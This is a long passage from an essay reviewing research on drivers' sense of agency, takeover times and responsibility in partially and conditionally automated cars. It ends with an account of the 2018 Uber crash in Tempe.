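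They expect this loss to cause disuse and misuse. Disuse means that people reject a system that seems to leave them no say. Misuse means that a level 2 or level 3 driver relies on the system too much, stops paying attention and then struggles when she has to drive again. They propose agency calibration, which means adjusting how much agency people feel until neither problem occurs. Designers would do this mainly through the car's displays, sounds and controls. A later JRC policy brief repeats the argument and calls for efficient ways to measure and calibrate the sense of agency.

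Fernández Llorca and Gómez cite three experiments for the claim that agency falls with automation. Two of them support it.

### Avoiding a collision in the air

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) asked 13 people to keep a simulated aircraft clear of other traffic. When an alarm signalled a conflict, participants chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. The screen then showed whether the manoeuvre had worked.

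The researchers automated this procedure in stages. At the lowest level, the participant did everything. At the second, software chose the heading. At the third, it also set the heading, so the participant only pressed the button. At the highest, the software did all three steps and the participant watched.

The result appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the command, and participants estimated the delay. Longer estimates mean weaker intentional binding, which suggests a weaker sense of agency. The estimates grew with each level of automation, and the effect was large (F(3,36) = 26.15, p < 0.01). Participants also reported feeling less strongly that they had avoided the collision themselves.

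At the three lower levels the participant pressed the same button, so a missing action cannot explain the weaker binding there. The weaker binding may still reflect perceived causality more than agency. In their review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) take the result to mean that automation also weakens people's perception that their action caused the effect. Haggard and colleagues had also found hardly any binding at a delay of 650 milliseconds, and Berberian and colleagues used much longer delays, so the two experiments may not have measured quite the same thing.

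In the second experiment, Yun and colleagues (2018) found that drivers felt less agency when driving with assistance than when driving manually. The difference was 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call medium-sized.

### The joystick study

The third experiment, *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), found that the sense of agency rose with automation and started to fall only when automation exceeded 90 percent. Fernández Llorca and Gómez, however, cite it as evidence that agency simply declines as automation increases.

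In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably from side to side and kept changing width. After each trial of about 17 seconds, they rated from 1 to 7 how much control they felt they had over the cursor and how well they had done.

The computer blended their input with its own by removing a fixed share of their error. Suppose the centre of the bar is 1,200 pixels from the left edge of the screen and the joystick points to 1,300, an error of 100 pixels. At 33 percent automation the computer removes 33 of those pixels, so the cursor appears at 1,267. At 90 percent it appears at 1,210. At 100 percent it sits exactly on the centre, wherever the joystick points. In some trials the computer hindered participants by enlarging their error instead.

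The table shows the first experiment. The last two columns compare the ratings with those for full manual control.

| Automation | Error on screen if the joystick is 100 pixels off | Feeling of control | Feeling of having done well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% hindrance | 166 pixels | Lower | Lower |
| 33% hindrance | 133 pixels | No clear difference | Lower |
| None | 100 pixels | – | – |
| 33% help | 67 pixels | Higher | Higher |
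| 66% help | 34 pixels | No clear difference | Higher |
| 100% | 0 pixels | Lower | Higher |

The second experiment tested 80, 85, 90 and 95 percent to find where the decline began. Ueda and colleagues conclude that a small contribution may be enough to maintain a person's sense of agency while the machine performs most of the task.

The increase was modest. In the first experiment, only the 33 percent setting produced clearly more agency than manual control. Even so, the study shows that more automation does not always mean less agency.

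Perhaps the joystick and flight tasks produced such different results because participants with the joystick did not know about the help, while those in the flight simulator could see which steps the software had taken over. But ignorance is probably not the whole explanation. In an earlier experiment that Ueda and colleagues describe, people pressed keys to move a dot into a square, and a computer stopped the dot from moving away from the square. They felt more control with this help than without it, and a later study found the same even after the researchers told participants about the computer.

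A more important difference is that participants in the joystick task had to keep moving the joystick, because the cursor vanished if they paused for more than a second, and the cursor kept going where they wanted. In the flight task, the software took over whole steps, beginning with the decision. Haptic shared control resembles the joystick task, but a hands-free level 2 car does not, because the driver watches without adding anything to the steering. This corresponds to 100 percent on the joystick task's scale, where participants' sense of agency fell.

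The joystick study also gives a reason to be wary of strong feelings of agency. At 90 percent automation, a participant who is 100 pixels off sees an error of only 10 pixels. If the computer suddenly stopped helping, the cursor would jump to where she had really been pointing. Until then she would have felt in control, with little sign that her own tracking was poor.

### Brakes that share the driver's intention

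If a driver's sense of agency depends on the machine doing what the driver wants, an assistance system could act strongly without weakening it. Wen, Yun and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with 19 young men (*Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, 2021).

In each of 40 trials, the participant drove at about 60 km/h until another car overtook him, cut in 30 metres ahead and slowed abruptly. Oncoming traffic kept him from steering round it, so he had to brake. In half of the trials, software began braking a tenth of a second after the other car slowed. People needed about 0.7 seconds to reach the pedal, so at that speed the software started braking about 10 metres sooner.

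Participants rated their control over the car's speed equally highly with and without help, at more than 5 out of 7. With help, they thought they had driven better, and they held a steadier speed afterwards, but their distance from the car in front was not clearly steadier.

This is encouraging, because the software improved the driving without measurably reducing the sense of agency. But the researchers chose the number of participants to detect a loss as large as the one Yun and colleagues had found, so a loss half that size could easily have gone unnoticed. They also didn't tell participants that the system existed, so some drivers may have felt in control because they mistook the software's braking for their own. That mistake is harder to make when drivers know their car can brake automatically.

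In the experiment, the driver and the software could easily share an intention, because every driver wanted to slow down and the software had that information. On a real road, a driver who sees a car cut in may prefer to change lanes, and software that braked hard at that moment would interfere with what she was trying to do.

At level 3, the car decides when the driver should take over, and she may disagree. *Examining Drivers’ Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) used a simulator and 33 participants to study how handovers affect drivers' sense of agency. It also measured how dangerous the handovers seemed, how much drivers trusted the car, and whether they agreed with its decisions to hand over control. Measuring agreement is useful because it shows whether the handover matched what the driver wanted, but it does not show whether she drives well after taking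 over.

### A flash that makes people feel in control

Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, asked 24 people to stop a moving black circle inside a square by pressing a key that worked as a brake. In 90 of every 105 trials, the circle stopped by itself and the key had no effect. Participants were warned that this would happen in some trials.

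In half of these automatic trials, the circle flashed white when the participant pressed the key. The flash had no effect on where or when the circle stopped. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how much they felt that they had stopped the circle themselves.

| Trial | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Automatic, no flash | 5.82 |
| Automatic, flash when the key was pressed | 6.08 |
| Manual, the key applied the brake | 6.80 |

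The useless flash raised the rating by about a quarter of the difference between automatic and manual control. In a separate block of trials, a flash at a random moment lowered the rating, so the effect did not come merely from drawing attention to the circle. A second experiment with 24 new participants replicated the effect, but a white square that appeared above the circle after the key press made no clear difference. The flash had no effect on a third group, who knew that they controlled every stop.

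Perhaps more surprisingly, without any flash, people still gave themselves almost 6 out of 10 for stopping a circle that their key press had not affected. Nakashima and Kumada (2020), in *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation*, had already studied two features of everyday tools that may sustain such an illusion: a clear goal and an outcome that emerges gradually. A car that slows smoothly towards a stop line has both, so a driver who touches the pedal while the software is braking may easily believe that she stopped the car.

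Nakashima and Kumada also found that the flash helped most for people who had lost the most agency under automation (r = 0.43), and suggest that it might suit those who feel left out. The correlation supports this idea only weakly, because they calculated both the loss and the gain by subtracting the same no-flash rating. Anyone who happened to give low ratings in those trials would seem to have both lost and gained more.

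They warn that an illusory sense of agency could make people careless and cause accidents, and that designers could use it to deceive users. They add that the flash would not help someone who only supervises, because she performs no action for the system to respond to. It would therefore be of no use to a hands-free level 2 driver for most of her trip.

### Does a stronger feeling make a better supervisor?

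These experiments show that design can raise or lower ratings of agency and that automation can weaken binding. The safety argument holds only if drivers who feel more agency also watch the road better or intervene sooner.

It is plausible that a weaker sense of agency makes drivers less safe, but the evidence about drivers that Wen, Kuroki and Asama offer is indirect. They argue that a driver who loses the sense of agency may stop engaging with the driving and rely too much on the system, treating a level 2 car as if it were level 3. They point out that people prefer actions that give them a sense of agency, so a driver who gets none from supervising has less reason to keep supervising. They cite reports of people asleep in Teslas on Autopilot, and an experiment in which drivers with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road still failed to avoid an obstacle. This evidence suggests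 that drivers disengaged, but doesn't establish that a weak sense of agency was the cause.

An experiment by Fu and colleagues (2020), which Wen, Yun and colleagues describe, has the same limitation. It compared three versions of automatic emergency braking. Drivers whose system missed half of the potential collisions stayed the most engaged and had no crashes. With the two more sensitive versions, many drivers responded too late to a danger that the system had not detected, and crashed. Reliable help had evidently made them less ready to respond. They may have felt less agency, but they may also just have learned to expect the car to brake.

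Inattention could also be the cause of a weaker sense of agency rather than its result, because a driver who has stopped watching the road does less. If so, restoring the feeling with a well-placed flash would not make her watch the road again.

A weak sense of agency is also not always a fault. A level 3 user watching a film in a traffic queue is not driving, and she would be right to feel that she isn't. Too strong a sense of agency can be worse if it convinces a driver that she could stop in time when she couldn't. In the Delft simulator study, the drivers who reacted later to a hidden failure reported more control, although that result was statistically fragile.

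Researchers could test whether a stronger sense of agency makes supervision safer by changing drivers' sense of agency while leaving their real influence the same. Two groups would drive the same assisted car, but only one would have a light that responds to each small movement of the wheel. The software would then steer towards a motorcyclist without warning. The group with the light should intervene sooner if the sense of agency improves supervision, but may intervene later if the light merely reassures them. None of the experiments above made this comparison, so the safety benefit is still a hypothesis.

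### What drivers say they want

The argument about disuse has a similar gap. Fernández Llorca and Gómez support it with a study by Nastjuk and colleagues (2020), in which people who more strongly wanted to control the driving were less willing to use automated cars. But wanting control is different from feeling that one lacks it. Someone who enjoys driving may refuse an automated car even if it gives her a strong sense of agency.

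*Information vs situation* (2025), a study from Uppsala University, asked 206 licensed drivers how much autonomy they would allow a car. The drivers looked at pictures online and imagined themselves in the driver's seat in two scenarios. In one, another car cut in dangerously on a busy motorway and their own car braked. In the other, their car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and then a school came into view. Each scenario had three scenes, and in each scene the drivers chose what they would do, from taking over the driving (level 0) to checking their phone (level 3).

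Half of the participants saw a simple display with the car's speed and a map. The others saw everything the car was processing and what it planned to do. The fuller display made people somewhat more trusting and comfortable, mostly after something unexpected happened. However, it increased how much autonomy they allowed the car in only one of the six scenes, when the car slowed down on the suburban street.

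The road mattered much more. People allowed the car less autonomy on the motorway, even in the first scene, before anything had gone wrong. Motorway traffic is easier for software, but participants seem to have thought more about the speed and the other drivers. Their trust was also more consistent between the two roads (a correlation of 0.62) than the autonomy they allowed (0.34), so a person who trusts her car may still want to drive it herself in certain places.

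*I don't like things where I do not have control* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025) reports in full the comments that fourteen participants added, one of which is the paper's title. Another participant thought the car was doing what it should, but would be happier knowing they could take over if necessary. Several worried more about other drivers than about the car.

The Uppsala researchers acknowledge that people looking at still pictures may misjudge what they would do in traffic. They also asked about trust, comfort and choices rather than the sense of agency itself. But their results do suggest that manufacturers cannot overcome disuse just by telling people more about what the car is doing.

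The display drivers like most is not necessarily the safest. *Information vs situation* describes a simulator experiment by Koo and colleagues (2015) in which a car announced its automatic braking in advance. Drivers preferred to hear only the reason for braking, such as an obstacle ahead. They drove most safely when they heard both what the car was doing and why, but hearing both also gave them more negative feelings.

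### Placebo controls and real influence

Fernández Llorca and Gómez mention the placebo buttons at pedestrian crossings with some approval, because they think the sense of agency these buttons give people discourages them from crossing when they shouldn't. Pedestrians can often settle who goes first by making eye contact with a driver, and Fernández Llorca and Gómez ask how a driverless car could give pedestrians the same sense of agency.

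Suppose a light on the front of the car comes on when a pedestrian raises her hand. The light is useful if it means that the car has detected her and will stop. But if it comes on for any raised hand, it only confirms her gesture, like the flash in the Kyoto experiment, and she may step out in front of the car because she thinks she has stopped it.

A placebo button is easiest to defend in a robotaxi, where nobody relies on the passenger to supervise. A "drive more gently" button that plays a chime but changes nothing might calm a nervous passenger. If the robotaxi is safer than the car she would otherwise have driven, the deception might even prevent injuries. But she may press the button when she is frightened and wait for a response instead of asking the car to stop. Passengers who learn that the button is fake also have reason to doubt the real button that ends the trip.

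A placebo control is much harder to defend when the driver has to supervise. She needs to know what her controls will do, and one that responds reassuringly but has no effect misleads her about that.

Agency calibration, as Fernández Llorca and Gómez define it, does not rule out such tricks, because it aims for whatever feeling prevents disuse and misuse. A better aim is to match people's sense of agency to their real influence, which would sometimes mean making them feel less agency. It should be obvious to the driver of a level 3 car that she is not steering while the car drives itself through a queue, and that she is steering once she takes over. Regulation 157 already helps make the takeover clear by forbidding the system to switch to a level 2 mode at that point.

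When people feel too little agency, designers can often give them more influence rather than the illusion of it. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on how people interact with machines, describes an experiment in which participants felt the most agency when they had the most options and the least when they had only one. A robotaxi could let its passenger choose between two routes, or tell it to wait for a larger gap in traffic before turning, as long as it acts on what the passenger chooses.

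Engineers could use a simulator to check whether a driver's sense of agency matches her actual influence over the car. They would pause the drive at an awkward moment, ask her what would happen if she braked or turned the wheel, and then let her try it.

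## Can people watch an automated vehicle and intervene in time?

A driver may know exactly what her controls do and still use them too late, because the car keeps moving while she notices that something is wrong, understands it and acts. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation makes intervening in time harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, but most of her argument applies to cars.

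### The work that automation leaves behind

Designers often automate a process because they think its human operator is unreliable. According to Bainbridge, they then leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. On a motorway, this leaves the driver to deal with roadworks or a mattress that has fallen off a van.

She also gets less practice for these cases. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator adjusts a plant with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. But when she has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, and she needs more skill than usual.

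A driver taking over from the automation also needs up-to-date knowledge of the traffic situation. Bainbridge mentions plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas a driver who looks up from a film has a few seconds to understand what is happening on the road.

A company installs a computer because it does the job better than a person, and then asks a person to check the computer. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task, because the person cannot follow the computer's calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The computer may also mask a fault by compensating for it. If a tyre slowly loses air, for example, a steering motor might correct the pull to one side so well that the driver feels nothing until the motor reaches its limit.

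Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, and drivers differ from plant operators. Most people with a level 2 car still steer it themselves on some roads, so their skills should fade more slowly than those of plant operators.

### Losing track of the situation

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of the argument in an experiment published in 1995. Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and then the system failed. People with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do. How much they lost track of the situation depended largely on how much control the system had left them. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost track because they had stopped working things out for themselves and were passively receiving information.

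Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. "Out of the loop" here describes a person's state of mind, so the problem can affect a level 2 driver even though the design keeps her in the loop.

One of two other processes that make it worse is vigilance decline, the loss of attention that comes from watching for something that hardly ever happens. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's 1950 studies to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. She adds that making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

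Complacency is a driver's assumption that she needn't check the car because it has driven safely so far. It can affect someone who is wide awake, and her experience seems to justify it. If a car made a dangerous mistake on one in every thousand trips (an invented figure), about 61 percent of drivers would see no mistake in their first 500 trips (0.999 to the power of 500). Their experience would give them good reason to trust the car, but they would have had no practice in correcting it.

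### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured takeover time from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

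Much of this variation comes from what researchers asked people to do. In one experiment, participants had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car counted down from 60 seconds, and participants took an average of 19.8 seconds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that takeover time depends on motivation as well as ability. People with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat.

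They also compared conditions within the same studies. A time budget is the time from the request until the system reaches its limit.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | 0.29 seconds longer |
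| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five studies or fewer. Age made no consistent difference, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

Most of these experiments created an emergency. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied ordinary handovers, such as those at a motorway exit. In a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), 26 participants either read a newspaper or monitored the system. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and those reading a newspaper were slower and more variable. Designers therefore cannot assume that drivers will respond quickly to a non-urgent request, though the results do not show that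 drivers would be as slow to react in an emergency.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) is the newest large review and covers 100 articles. Researchers often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, but some studies in the review suggest that this is too short for many people. Recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver needs and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended budgets left another 6 seconds. Liang and colleagues also warn against very long budgets, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat the request to take over as a false alarm.

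### Why the average misleads

Suppose nine drivers each take over in 2 seconds and a tenth takes 12. The average is 3 seconds, but a car that gives everyone 7 seconds to take over, more than twice the average, still gives the tenth driver too little time.

Real takeover times are lopsided, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones. The slow ones matter most for crashes. The published averages may also be too low, because they leave out people who never responded. Zhang and colleagues therefore say their results cannot show how much time is safe. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) quotes Stanton making a similar point, that designers have to accommodate the full range of drivers.

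At 130 km/h, a car covers about 36 metres every second. The table shows how far it travels at constant speed before the driver acts.

| Time until the driver acts | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 seconds (Eriksson and Stanton's fastest) | 32 m | 69 m |
| 3 seconds (slightly above Zhang and colleagues' average) | 50 m | 108 m |
| 7 seconds (a common time budget) | 117 m | 253 m |
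| 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| 25.7 seconds (Eriksson and Stanton's slowest) | 428 m | 928 m |

Once the driver brakes, a car travelling at 130 km/h needs about another 81 metres to stop, assuming it slows at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. If a stationary car is 150 metres ahead, a driver who brakes after 1 second stops with about 30 metres to spare, while one who brakes after 3 seconds has only 42 metres left and hits the car at about 90 km/h.

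In the last row, a level 3 car under UN Regulation 157 could have stopped by itself, without waiting any longer for the driver, about 7 seconds before the driver acted. At the other extreme, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes real-vehicle tests in which two cars warned the driver only about half a second before they left their lane. At 130 km/h, a car travels 18 metres in that time, and hardly anyone who relied on such a warning could act on it.

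### Hands on the wheel without understanding

Liang and colleagues note that researchers usually count a driver as in control once she has turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way. She can do either without knowing what is beside her. Researchers using this measure would record a fast takeover even if she grabbed the wheel after 2 seconds, swerved away from some cones and hit a motorcyclist she hadn't seen.

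Zhang and colleagues warn that a short takeover time can be a sign of danger, because some studies found that people under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered too hard. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study by Sanghavi and colleagues in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds of warning but most safely with 7. In another study, by Tan and Zhang, drivers understood their surroundings best with 16 to 30 seconds of warning, so drivers can evidently resume control well before they fully understand the situation.

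It is less clear how much that understanding improves a takeover. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reviews conflicting results. Clark, McLaughlin and Feng found that less aware drivers were slower to press a takeover button, but Jia, Huang and Du found that greater awareness did not always make people faster, especially in complex situations. Agrawal and Peeta found that awareness before the takeover did not significantly affect collision risk or how hard drivers responded, while stress made both worse. One possible reason is that a driver can know where every car is and still be too flustered to choose between braking and steering.

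People also differ in how well they take over. *Highly automated driving*, a study of individual abilities, found that working memory best predicted whether someone avoided a collision after taking over, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. If Bainbridge is right, years of automated driving would erode the last of these.

### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

Slow reactions were not the main problem in test-track experiments that Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018. Drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably. After about half an hour, the car in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a large rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond.

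The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch. The drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it, so they did not realise in time that they had to act.

Unlike an ordinary driver, a supervisor has to wait to see whether the car will brake before she knows whether to intervene. Suppose her car is travelling at 130 km/h and normally starts braking 120 metres before a stationary vehicle. Stopping takes 81 metres of hard braking, which leaves her 39 metres, or just over a second, to notice that the car hasn't started braking and press the pedal herself. If she always brakes earlier to be safe, she overrides the system each time and might as well be driving.

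The test-track drivers faced a staged failure after the car had performed well for a long time. Drivers on public roads may have seen their own car make mistakes and so be more suspicious of it, though they may become less suspicious as the software improves.

### What happens on ordinary roads

People intervene in real traffic, often before any warning. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 video clips of level 2 takeovers by 364 drivers. The recordings came from openpilot, an add-on system that either drove the car or recorded while the factory system drove. Wang and Zhou selected 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in her lane or following another car, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights. In 65.6 percent of cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the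 system switched off.

They examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was closing on the one ahead, using time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 6 seconds. In 78.5 percent of these takeovers, time to collision reached a lower minimum in the 5 seconds after the system switched off than in the 5 seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

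The gap was already closing when the driver took over, and brakes take time to reverse that, so the tightest moment would often come after the driver acted. The finding therefore does not show that taking over made things worse. Wang and Zhou sensibly conclude that safety systems should keep assessing the danger after a takeover. They also found takeovers were more likely when the car closed the gap faster than a model of human braking predicted, which suggests that people notice when a car brakes later than they would. But every clip contains a takeover, so the data cannot show how often a driver should have intervened and didn't.

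Crash statistics should reflect both kinds of case, and so far they show little safety benefit from partial automation. In July 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the affiliated Highway Loss Data Institute published studies of partially automated Nissan and BMW cars. The studies found no convincing evidence that the automation prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic emergency braking. Insurance records usually show whether a car has such a system but not whether it was on, so analyses based on them could miss a benefit or a harm. According to a headline in Claims Journal, the National Transportation Safety Board said in spring 2026 that hands-free driving systems do not improve safety.

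In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson identified three more fatal crashes in the United States in which federal filings recorded Tesla's Autopilot or FSD as engaged (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). The public filings are partly redacted, so readers can learn little from them about what the driver or the software did.

### Asleep at the wheel

On 10 September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois wrote to the US transport secretary about Tesla drivers who seemed to be asleep. His letter cited a report by NBC News, which had found 43 videos of people apparently sleeping in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. He asked whether NHTSA knew of such videos and whether it had evaluated Tesla's safeguards.

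The videos are weak evidence of how often drivers fall asleep while using automation. Nobody has confirmed that every driver was asleep, some may have staged the scene, and most people who doze off are never filmed. People also fall asleep in cars without automation, but those cars usually leave the lane within seconds, so there is little time to film them. The videos do suggest that a car can keep driving for some time with a driver who is in no state to supervise it.

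A crash the following month may be an example. Digital Trends reports that just before midnight on 13 October, a Tesla drove through a closure on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, where police were dealing with an earlier fatal crash. Cones, flares and emergency lights marked the scene. The Tesla hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside.

The 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving switched on. Investigators have not independently confirmed that it was on at the moment of impact, though the vehicle's data logs could show whether it was. The police have not released the car's model or software version. If his account is true, the software failed to respond properly to the closure, and the driver monitoring failed to stop him from relying on it while asleep. Otherwise, the crash is evidence only about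 the driver. Either way, one crash cannot show whether such systems make sleeping drivers more or less dangerous overall.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Camera monitoring addresses the most obvious failure, a driver who isn't looking. In Victor's experiments, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road. But when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards of 14 partially automated systems in March 2024, it rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. Manufacturers have updated their software since, and the ratings assessed the systems' design, not their crash rates. Drivers can also evade monitoring. The larger limitation is that monitoring would not have flagged the 21 drivers who watched the obstacle until they hit it.

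The evidence for stronger warnings is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that people respond faster when a warning includes sound or vibration, which costs manufacturers little to add. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles in the United States for an update that made visual alerts more prominent and could suspend automated steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later, after crashes in cars with the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate. The update may still have prevented other crashes.

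A warning also depends on the system detecting its own difficulty. In March 2026, NHTSA stepped up an investigation covering about 3.2 million Teslas because Full Self-Driving may fail to recognise when glare, dust or something similar has reduced its visibility, or to warn the driver adequately. If the system doesn't recognise the problem, the driver gets no takeover request. Experiments that time drivers from that request do not measure how long they would take to respond without one.

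Practice helps people respond to takeover requests, at least in the short term. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over, and a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres in that second. Zhang and colleagues recommend focusing on training rather than new kinds of alert. But the second takeover usually came in the same session or soon afterwards, so the result does not show that the benefit would last through a year of uneventful commuting. Instructions alone are less promising, since Victor's drivers had received them. Bainbridge thought that operators should either take manual control briefly in every shift or practise in a simulator. A driver could similarly steer by hand for part of each commute. Bainbridge also found it ironic that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice.

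Shared control is meant to keep drivers involved, rather than re-engage them after they have stopped paying attention. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a laboratory study of a control task, found that people recovered worse from a system failure when automation had been carrying out the actions. This supports having drivers do some of the steering themselves, though the study did not involve cars. The faster reactions with shared control in the Delft simulator study also support this, but no participant in either study had to stay involved for months.

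Bainbridge did not think any of this would be enough for failures that leave only a few seconds to respond. A process that can fail this way needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She wrote that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

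## Who is responsible when control was shared?

A court may have to decide whether to blame a car's supervisor for responding too late, even if the car left her only a second or two to respond. Most people accept that responsibility should depend on control, which is why passengers aren't fined when the driver speeds. But a company can make someone responsible for overseeing a machine without giving her much control over what it does.

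One worry is that nobody will be responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that the manufacturer or operator of a machine has traditionally been responsible for what it does, but that neither can predict, even in principle, how a learning machine will behave. Suppose a car has learned to treat a pattern of shadows as open road, and hits someone standing in the shadows. Its engineers had tested it carefully, and the passenger was asleep. Matthias thought it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible in such a case. He concluded that society must either give up learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

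The opposite worry is that people will blame whoever was nearest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility may fall on a person who had limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, who are legally responsible for an aircraft even while software controls almost everything it does.

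### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when one of Uber's test cars hit and killed her. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo XC90. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so she was on the loop.

The table follows the reconstruction in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

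| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Software's prediction or action | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | – | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane | Looking down |
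| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Switches off as she takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

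The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object, usually a stationary one, although she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

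Once the software recognised the danger, its braking rules made things worse. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software waited one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or changing the braking very abruptly. This gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to act, but the software didn't alert her when the wait began. After that second, it could brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

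The car could still have slowed considerably before hitting her. By rough arithmetic, if it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit her at about 29 km/h, assuming the brakes reached full force instantly.

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but they were off whenever Uber's software was driving, because their radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with these systems active. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research got a similar result on a test track, where a standard XC90 either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting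 it.

### What Vasquez and Uber did

While the car was moving, Vasquez spent about a third of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. According to a streaming service's records, her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data did not support this. Her lawyers gave a different account, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They said that she was looking at a work messaging program and that the show was playing on another phone, on the passenger seat.

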